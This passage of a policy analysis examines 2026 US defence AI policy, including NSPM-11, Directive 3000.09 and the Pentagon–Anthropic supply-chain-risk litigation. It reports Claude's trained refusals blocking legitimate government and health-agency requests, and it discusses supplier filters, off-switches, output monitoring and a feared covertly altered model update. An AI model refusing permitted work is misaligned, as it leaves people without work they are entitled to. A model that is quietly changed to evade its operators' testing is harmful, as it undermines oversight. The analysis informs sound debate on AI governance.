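The memo then created a way to lift those restraints quickly. A "Barrier Removal Board", set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly. It can waive "non-statutory requirements" and send other obstacles up the hierarchy for an immediate decision. The board cannot waive testing that Congress has required by statute. But the department's ethical principles for AI, its guidance on responsible use and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy. The directive has its own waiver procedure, so officials could argue that the board may not bypass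 it. Even so, the chain of command can waive much of the restraint that its supporters point to, because that restraint is not law.

The memo also changed what the department means by "Responsible AI". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, traces the change in its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Since 2021 the term had meant designing, testing and using AI according to five ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. Under the January strategy, it also means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, a concession the department wants from suppliers.

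The memo's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" attracts particular attention. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what people intend, and in that sense the claim is alarming. But the word may only mean agreement among the department's many offices. Courtney treats the sentence as a remark about the department's culture.

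### NSPM-11 clause by clause

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It covers defence, intelligence and other agencies that run national security systems. Its policy section has four "pillars".

Adoption requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced commercial models broadly available "without delay". Adaptation means taking commercial or open-source technology from a range of large and small suppliers, and customising it or building in-house where security or the mission rules out the commercial product.

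Assurance covers testing and control. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. "Controllability", for example, is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them when necessary. This is a demanding standard, and an agency that met it for Maven would have most of the records needed to investigate the Minab strike.

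Assurance also includes the bar on supplier interference. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the exception for approved actions covers the whole list or only modification. The White House fact sheet accompanying the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies it to the whole list, which would allow an off-switch that the government had agreed to. If the exception covers only modification, even an agreed off-switch would be forbidden.

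Claude's classified deployment seems to have satisfied this clause already, if Anthropic is right about its lack of control. OpenAI's arrangement fits the clause less well, because the company runs safety systems alongside its model, and if these can block a request, they can prevent use. Unless the government has approved them, the clause puts them at risk.

The last pillar, accountability, forbids agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance at every level. The surveillance ban adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. It does not restrict the practices that worry critics most, such as buying location data in bulk, to the extent that they are legal.

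The clause that most concerns suppliers requires the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy section. They may do so "for default", meaning the company failed to perform, or "for convenience", meaning the government no longer wants the contract. The clause also covers subcontractors. Claude reached most military users through Palantir, so a rule limited to direct contracts would not have covered that use.

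The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct, set how many incidents make one, or give the company a procedure for contesting the finding. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Given the dispute with Anthropic that winter, the firm is surely right about the motive. It is less clear that the text covers these companies, because a usage policy is a promise by the customer, and a company that relies on promises has no capability to disable anything.

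Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year when national security requires the relationship to continue. Acceptable reasons include operational need, testing and sharing threat intelligence. Within 30 days of granting a waiver, the agency head must personally report it in writing to the President's advisers on national security and on science and technology.

The memorandum is much stricter about these waivers than about surveillance. An agency that keeps a disfavoured supplier must explain itself to the White House within a month, but an agency that finds its analysts have misused a model against Americans does not have to report it under the accountability pillar. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly concluded that the civil liberties commitments are clear but lack a dedicated enforcement mechanism, and that the burden falls on commanders and agency heads.

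### What the deadlines have produced

NSPM-11 gave agencies until 3 September 2026 (90 days) for some tasks and 3 October 2026 (120 days) for others. The termination clause has no deadline and applied immediately.

| Task | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | No revision appears to be public |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | No policy appears to be public |
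| Classified annex | 3 September | Secret, so outsiders cannot tell |
| Roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | 3 September | NSPM-11 does not require publication |
| Faster purchasing, security partnerships with companies, shared data and models | 3 October | NSPM-11 does not require publication |
| Reserve of outside AI experts, training curriculum | 3 October | NSPM-11 does not require publication |
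| Strategy for AI risk, standard test methods | 3 October | White House officials review both before any publication |

The directive is the most important of these. Three months after the deadline, the public version still dated from January 2023. The department may have finished a revision and kept it internal, but it published both earlier versions, in 2012 and 2023.

While the revision was pending, outside experts argued about what it should say. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed a larger change, which was to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, even if the missile is ordinary.

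The CSIS proposal would matter a great deal for commercial AI because a version of the directive that covered targeting software could bring Maven, and the language models inside it, under senior review for the first time. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the current directive has detailed procedures for weapons such as guided missiles and drones but no specific testing protocols for AI.

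The 2023 directive doesn't require a human in the loop for lethal systems. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean a commander's judgment when launching the weapon, long before it selects a target. Small Wars Journal nonetheless expected the directive's revision to keep "human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal systems while relaxing the rules for lower-risk ones.

The missing governance policy has received less attention but probably affects more people. It was supposed to come from the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, a body of agencies that sets security rules for classified and military networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out how that committee works, but its stated purpose is cybersecurity. The AI policy was to include "implementation and reporting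 requirements", which the accountability pillar lacks.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The public can therefore learn about the plans for the command more easily than about the rules its weapons will have to meet.

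### How the department checks itself

Until a revision appears, the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best public guide to internal review. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. For a new weapon of this kind, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Before formal development starts, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, and whether the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish its task within the intended time and area.
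2. Department lawyers carry out a preliminary legal review. In any weapons review they ask whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether a specific rule of law prohibits it.
3. Testers check the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to interfere.
4. Before the weapon reaches troops, senior officials must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research chief. They look at test results, training and instructions for operators, and the lawyers complete their review.
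5. If the weapon's behaviour later changes, for instance because it has learned from new data, testers must evaluate it again.

DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the directive also created a working group to help the senior reviewers. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. A legislative text, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to give notice of waivers.

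The process is serious, but its own designers acknowledged its limits. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Several categories of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including those that operators supervise while defending a base or ship against sudden attack. Claude in Maven never entered the process because an officer approves each strike, so the software does not count as an autonomous weapon under the directive.

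Ordinary checks apply to commercial AI of this kind. An official must grant an "authority to operate", accepting the security risks of running the software on a given network. Testers evaluate its performance. A department manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model is not tested on examples it was trained on. Military lawyers advise commanders on particular targets, but reviewing the tool that proposed them is a separate job. A lawyer relying on a file about a naval facility may therefore miss an error in it and give bad advice that looks sound.

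Responsible AI guidance is meant to cover what falls between network security and the individual strike. A 2022 plan split the work into 64 lines of effort. Under it, the central AI office writes guidance and each military service or agency carries it out. By February 2026, officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department.

GAO's October audit suggests that the guidance reaches those uses unevenly. The division responsible for it had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reported that nearly half of the 2022 plan was unfinished and that the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. GAO recommended that the AI office define who does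 what on the council and how often it should meet.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that respondents in four cases said no requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and respondents in three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) notes that the projects included tools for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. Ten selected cases out of 378 cannot establish a failure rate for the department, but they do show that a project can get well under way without its managers knowing whether anyone will monitor its outputs.

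The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 its chief reported to the deputy secretary. Now the office sits under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, says the move lets it work "much more quickly", although some analysts had warned that it could bury the office. The move makes one under secretary responsible for speeding up adoption and setting up the board that waives requirements, while his organization also includes the staff who promote responsible use. He is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

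### Does oversight cost speed and suppliers?

Officials are right that approval is slow. Courtney finds that all three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an authority to operate, so the 30-day target for new models is impossible to meet under normal procedures. When developers release models every few weeks, a six-month wait leaves military users several versions behind the public.

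But his examples suggest that much of the delay comes from duplication. Suppose the Air Force has certified an AI that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would have to start over, and would not even be required to read the Air Force's results, because the services have no common standard for what counts as sufficient evidence. The Army has a similar problem internally, since approval for its office network does not carry over to devices in the field.

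Sharing standards would save time without lowering them. Courtney thinks the Barrier Removal Board will not produce shared standards because it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. A waiver gets one model onto one network sooner, but the next model meets the same obstacle. He recommends a standing certification route with tiers of assurance.

The department's own record also supports this. ChatGPT's long wait to join GenAI.mil and the same-day arrival of a new Gemini model happened under the same rules, so integration and contracts, or already being on the platform, must explain much of the difference.

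In a more systematic study, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software, suits AI. The pathway has a planning phase, in which staff write strategies for buying, testing, security and support, and an execution phase, in which developers deliver the software in short cycles.

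Lugo and Davis, both at Purdue University, devised two hypothetical purchases, one of an AI system and one of conventional software. They divided each into episodes and traced these through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires. At each point they asked whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI purchase needs. They used eight properties that set AI apart, including its dependence on training data, its tendency to lose accuracy as conditions change and the difficulty of explaining its outputs.

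The pathway worked well for general needs such as cybersecurity and modular software. It gave weak or no direction on governing training data, tracing which version of a model did what, deciding when to retrain and managing declining accuracy. Other documents covered some of this, including controls for human oversight, but staff had to find them. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a purchasing team might need to consult, and say that each office relies on its own interpretation as a result. They recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and improving its standard documents.

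The study is based only on documents, collected in November 2025, before Hegseth's memo. It did not involve observing any real programme or measuring how long anything took. It still weakens the idea that there is simply too much oversight. A team buying an AI system seems to face many rules but little usable instruction on the things most likely to go wrong, and leaving each office to work out how to handle them presumably takes time as well. In its 2022 strategy, the department itself presented oversight as a way to move faster, arguing that commanders would adopt AI sooner if they had grounds to trust it.

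Officials also cite the work of reporting to Congress. The department had to write about 500 reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, and Michael told an audience that AI could cut the work on a report from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). If every report took 200 hours, the total would be 280,000 hours a year, or the work of about 140 full-time staff. For a department with a workforce of around 3 million, that is a modest amount of work to inform the people who fund it.

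The evidence is weaker for the claim that oversight drives away suppliers. Long approvals probably do hurt small companies, since a start-up cannot wait six months for revenue as easily as Google can. But eight companies signed up for classified networks in May, and the 2025 agreements with developers were already exempt from most standard purchasing rules. The best-known supplier to leave in 2026 was Anthropic, after a dispute with the department over the limits on use that it wanted to keep. NSPM-11 criticizes dependence on single vendors, yet the department's any-lawful-use policy led to the loss of the company that was reportedly its only source of a frontier model on classified systems.

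The memorandum may create new deterrents. A company that does not know what counts as a "pattern of conduct" has to account for the risk of losing all its national security work, including subcontracts. Crowell & Moring also question the planned reserve of private-sector AI experts, because participation could become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

### Objections from Tillipman and EPIC

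In *Governance as a “Blocker”*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, criticizes the January memo for treating governance and speed as a zero-sum trade. The memo treats security approvals, testing and contracting procedures as "blockers" that the Barrier Removal Board can waive. She argues that this makes safeguards negotiable when they used to be the starting point.

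Her second point is that once a supplier accepts any lawful use, the government has to manage the risks that the supplier's policy used to address. The memo also makes "model objectivity" a primary standard for purchases without defining it or giving contracting officers a way to measure it. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have shrunk the workforce that is supposed to make these judgments.

The point about staff is the most damaging, and GAO's finding about the seven empty posts, published months later, supports it. Waiving a requirement sensibly takes more expertise than following it, because somebody has to know what the requirement was meant to prevent. If the experts have left, the board will hear mainly from people who want the waiver. Tillipman calls this a risk to the integrity of procurement and expects it to grow as the workforce shrinks.

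The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 leaves out earlier safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that a framework issued with NSM-25 banned some uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum includes a commitment to respect civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on how to meet it. EPIC also objects to its references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many non-citizens in the United States.

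Some advocates of AI safeguards were more positive. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the updates to military policy and the plans to hire technical experts (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

In the fact sheet it issued on the day of signing, the administration argues that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened adoption with "ideological mandates", and left troops exposed by encouraging reliance on single vendors. The fact sheet calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable" and bases accountability on the chain of command, in which the American people elect a President whose authority passes down through the ranks to the soldier. On this account, a separate list of prohibited uses is unnecessary because a person is responsible for every use.

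That answers EPIC's objection in principle but not its practical complaint, because a commander who wants to comply still needs to know what to check. The overdue governance policy could specify this. Under NSPM-11, the policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. If the policy adopted those requirements, agencies would regain much of what EPIC says they have lost, though outsiders will not know whether this has happened unless the policy is published.

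The appeal to the American people also depends on their representatives being able to ask questions. On 20 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, President Trump ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If a committee asked Palantir what Maven showed the officer who approved the Minab strike, Palantir would have to tell the White House immediately, and the White House might block part of the answer.

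## The view that suppliers should set limits by contract

An any-lawful-use clause overrides the limits in a supplier's own terms. Supporters of these limits argue that the company that trained a model has seen it fail more often than any customer has. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an email to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Defense Department. He wrote that the company's proposed limits reflected its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess how the department ran its operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the email in its August ruling on the dispute that followed.

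Anthropic applied the argument to two uses. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a single mistake could do. It feared that in mass surveillance of Americans, Claude might collect more information about people than the official using it intended, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance existing law was not written to address.

The argument for letting suppliers set limits is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Developers may well be the first to learn whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer, which is a technical matter. But their experience in training language models gives them no special authority over the political question of whether the government should be able to compile a file on every law-abiding citizen.

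Contracts also bind as soon as both sides sign, while legislation can take years. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on the models' reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

A seller may refuse a sale. Even Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement supporting the government, accepted that a company may decline the government's business. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court in May that the government, for its part, can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs. The harder case is a company that sells but attaches conditions.

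### From usage policy to contract term

A usage policy usually starts as standard terms that every customer accepts. Anthropic's platform partners agreed to a looser version for military use. Those limits bind only the partner unless its own contract with the department includes them. Officials seem to have accepted that the limits applied to the department, since Michael later defended one use of Claude as permitted under the prime contractor's agreement. The department's replacement clause would apply through the same chain of contracts, allowing all lawful uses by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors.

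A supplier has several ways to enforce its terms. It can train the model to refuse prohibited requests, which works even when the supplier cannot see how the model is being used. But the model has little information beyond what the user types, and it can refuse legitimate users, as the ordinary version of Claude did with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The supplier can also add a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and can either block them or only record them. The filter in Claude Gov only keeps a record, which Anthropic cannot read.

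Staff on site can judge context better than a filter can. OpenAI has engineers with security clearances do this, although they work under the customer's secrecy rules. As a last resort, a supplier can withdraw its service. Microsoft could switch off an Israeli unit's subscriptions because it ran the cloud that the unit used. Anthropic could not cut off access this way. It could have declined to supply the next version, ended the contract or sued, but only after learning of a breach on a network it could not see into.

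Anthropic's limits therefore depended on the customer keeping its word. This is weak enforcement, but it has some value. Government lawyers read contracts, and the department would have had little reason to fight over two clauses it expected to ignore.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions to apply even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's published limits cover much the same ground.

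OpenAI's limits probably forbid less than Anthropic's, though the two sets look alike. Unless the department exempted OpenAI from Hegseth's any-lawful-use order, the company's limits can forbid little that the law permits. If the law were loosened, they would forbid even less, while Anthropic's prohibitions would have stayed the same.

OpenAI got more means of enforcement than Anthropic did. It has its own classifiers and cleared staff in place, whereas Anthropic had stricter terms but no way to check compliance. In a memo to employees that leaked to The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, and outsiders cannot test his claim while the oversight section of OpenAI's contract remains redacted.

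Less is public about Google's terms. Its May agreement covers "lawful operational use", but the contract documents released so far do not make clear whether Google has any right to monitor that use.

### The Anthropic dispute

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department was discussing putting Claude on its new portal, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. The tone stayed respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

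Events outside the negotiations made agreement harder. The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the department's use of the model, which made officials worry that the company might object to some missions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January required the any-lawful-use clause. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and the press reported both sides' positions.

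On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

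At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

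Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had used two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies specifically to the Defense Department. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

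In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Lin's injunction stayed in force, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the April order undid it. The two orders concerned different designations, and in her August ruling Lin treated the injunction as having been in force for more than five months. But Anthropic remained barred from the national security systems that the 2018 act covers.

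Other officials were meanwhile seeking Anthropic's help. After the company announced a new model, Mythos, in April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News reports cited in the California case said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, largely for Anthropic. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. Lin's orders had never required it to keep them. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because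 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why the two courts disagreed

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's business ban and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
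| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |

The wording of the laws explains part of the split. Section 3252 is aimed at an adversary who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open statement of which uses it will not allow. She also reasoned that an American supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions.

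She also found that the department had skipped steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth asserted that none was available without discussing any alternatives. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

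The 2018 act is broader. It covers "any person" and extends to someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, so a court can more easily find a risk without finding a hostile motive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

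Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so a "not" is almost certainly missing from the summary. If so, she disagreed with her colleagues about what the statute covers.

The statutes cannot explain why the courts split over speech and notice, since both applied constitutional principles to much the same events. The difference in the cases' scope explains a little of the split. Lin was also reviewing Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, for which the government admitted it had no statutory authority, and such a sweeping penalty makes it easier to infer that the government wanted to punish the company. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion, and the majority found that the department had acted because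 Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

But Lin also found the designation itself retaliatory, and she has the stronger evidence on motive. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown, but talking to reporters doesn't obviously make software more dangerous. Still, the majority reasonably argues that a company refusing an essential term might have lost its place as a supplier even if it had said nothing publicly.

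### The argument about a veto

The government's case starts with the risk to a commander who has planned an operation around a piece of software. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

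Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. To officials, it looked as if the supplier wanted a say in missions already under way.

The government also argued that it could not remove the risk by inspecting the product. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware. A supplier that disapproved of a customer's policies might quietly change the next version, and testers might miss the change. On this view, trust in the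 supplier is a security requirement, and a secretary who has lost that trust should not have to wait for proof of sabotage. The government added that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal adequately with a supplier that came in as a subcontractor.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, give a version of the objection that does not depend on Anthropic's conduct. They argue that a state loses authority over its decisions when a supplier controls what a model will refuse, when it changes, whether access continues and what the operator can inspect. Over time, they add, staff may also adapt their expectations to the product's limits. Even without bad intentions on anyone's part, an officer can formally approve every action and still choose only from options that a company's policies have shaped.

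This is a serious argument, but it conflates several different powers. A contractual prohibition does not physically prevent anyone from using the system. If an officer broke Anthropic's terms in an emergency, Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene, and the company would have a legal claim afterwards if it found out. A remote off-switch would give Anthropic an operational veto, but the government no longer maintains that the company had one. Michael warned on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates.

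Trained refusals are the more realistic danger. A military model can still decline a request it misreads, and no test covers every request. But the best-documented refusals came from the ordinary version of Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. For its own systems, the department tests each new version on prompts that imitate real tasks and decides when to install it. Some risk of an unexpected refusal remains, but models from OpenAI and Google also carry that risk, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other opaque models.

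The threat of a poisoned update also does not fit easily with what the government said it would still allow. In *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the law firm Wiley lists assurances that the Justice Department gave about the § 3252 designation. One was that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, although the government could forbid that separately. A saboteur could hide a flaw in that software too.

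Michael's story about the phone call is the most troubling part of the government's case. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in approving operations beyond its usage policy, and the company may have meant the call as a concession, since an exception is better than a flat ban. Even so, no commander should have to call a company for an exception while missiles are in the air, so the contract should set out emergency exceptions beforehand. The executive's question to the vendor matters less, because Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation and Amodei confirmed to the department that the company had no objection to that use.

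Wei and Shu's own remedy is to make models replaceable. The military would run its own software layer to route requests, apply limits, keep logs and require human approval, while commercial models behind that layer did the analysis. If one supplier left, another could take its place. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and it promotes a framework whose inner workings they keep secret. The basic idea is still sensible, and state-owned logs would also help investigators. But making models replaceable would weaken suppliers as overseers, because a company that the customer can quickly replace has little power to insist on anything.

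### Voters and rivals

Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces. A day earlier, Amodei had said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology's use in an ad hoc manner. This defence has some merit, because Anthropic's terms governed one product and officials could buy another or build their own.

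But a company can loosen private limits as freely as it sets them, a problem Hegseth did not mention. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for military users, and during the negotiations it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Nobody outside the company had a vote on those changes either. People who like a supplier's current limits have no assurance that it will keep them in its next contract or under its next chief executive.

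Competition makes it harder for a supplier to insist on contractual limits. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and other companies soon signed up for the classified networks. The department removed Claude even though it reportedly had a head start there. Suppliers could try to agree on shared limits, but an agreement among competitors about what they refuse to sell may break antitrust law.

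Some of the rivals' employees disagreed with their employers. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, from Thayer. The briefs for Anthropic include one from OpenAI and Google employees and another from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Such support may help a company hold firm or retain its staff, but it did not stop OpenAI and Google from signing.

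Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 and between 50 and 100 percent of its business connected with the department. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship. The government replied that the company was growing quickly, but most of the measures had been suspended by then. A start-up that sells mainly to the military is probably less able to survive losing the Pentagon's business than a large developer with millions of ordinary customers, so the suppliers that depend most on the military are the least likely to set limits.

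### What the case settled

Neither court doubted that the department may choose its suppliers. A usage policy can therefore limit military use of AI only while the department agrees to it, and the department withdrew its agreement in 2026.

The rulings concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic, so the judges did not have to decide whether a language model is fit to control a weapon or how far agencies may use one to watch Americans. Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have barred Claude from targeting work like that done before the Minab school strike, since Amodei considered such uses permitted as long as a human made the final decision.

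What a supplier can lose by refusing the government's terms is still unsettled. Under Lin's ruling, it can lose its contracts but keeps the right to compete for other work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department exclude the supplier's product even when it is part of another company's system. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, likewise warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors face greater uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

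Some of that uncertainty would remain even if Anthropic won before the full court, because NSPM-11's termination clause may give agencies another way to drop a company over its terms.

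## The view that Congress should write rules for named technologies and uses

An any-lawful-use clause makes the law the main outside limit on what the Defense Department does with a model. That gives Congress more power than it has so far used. If Congress prohibited a use, no such contract would permit it any longer, and the change would take effect immediately, without renegotiation.

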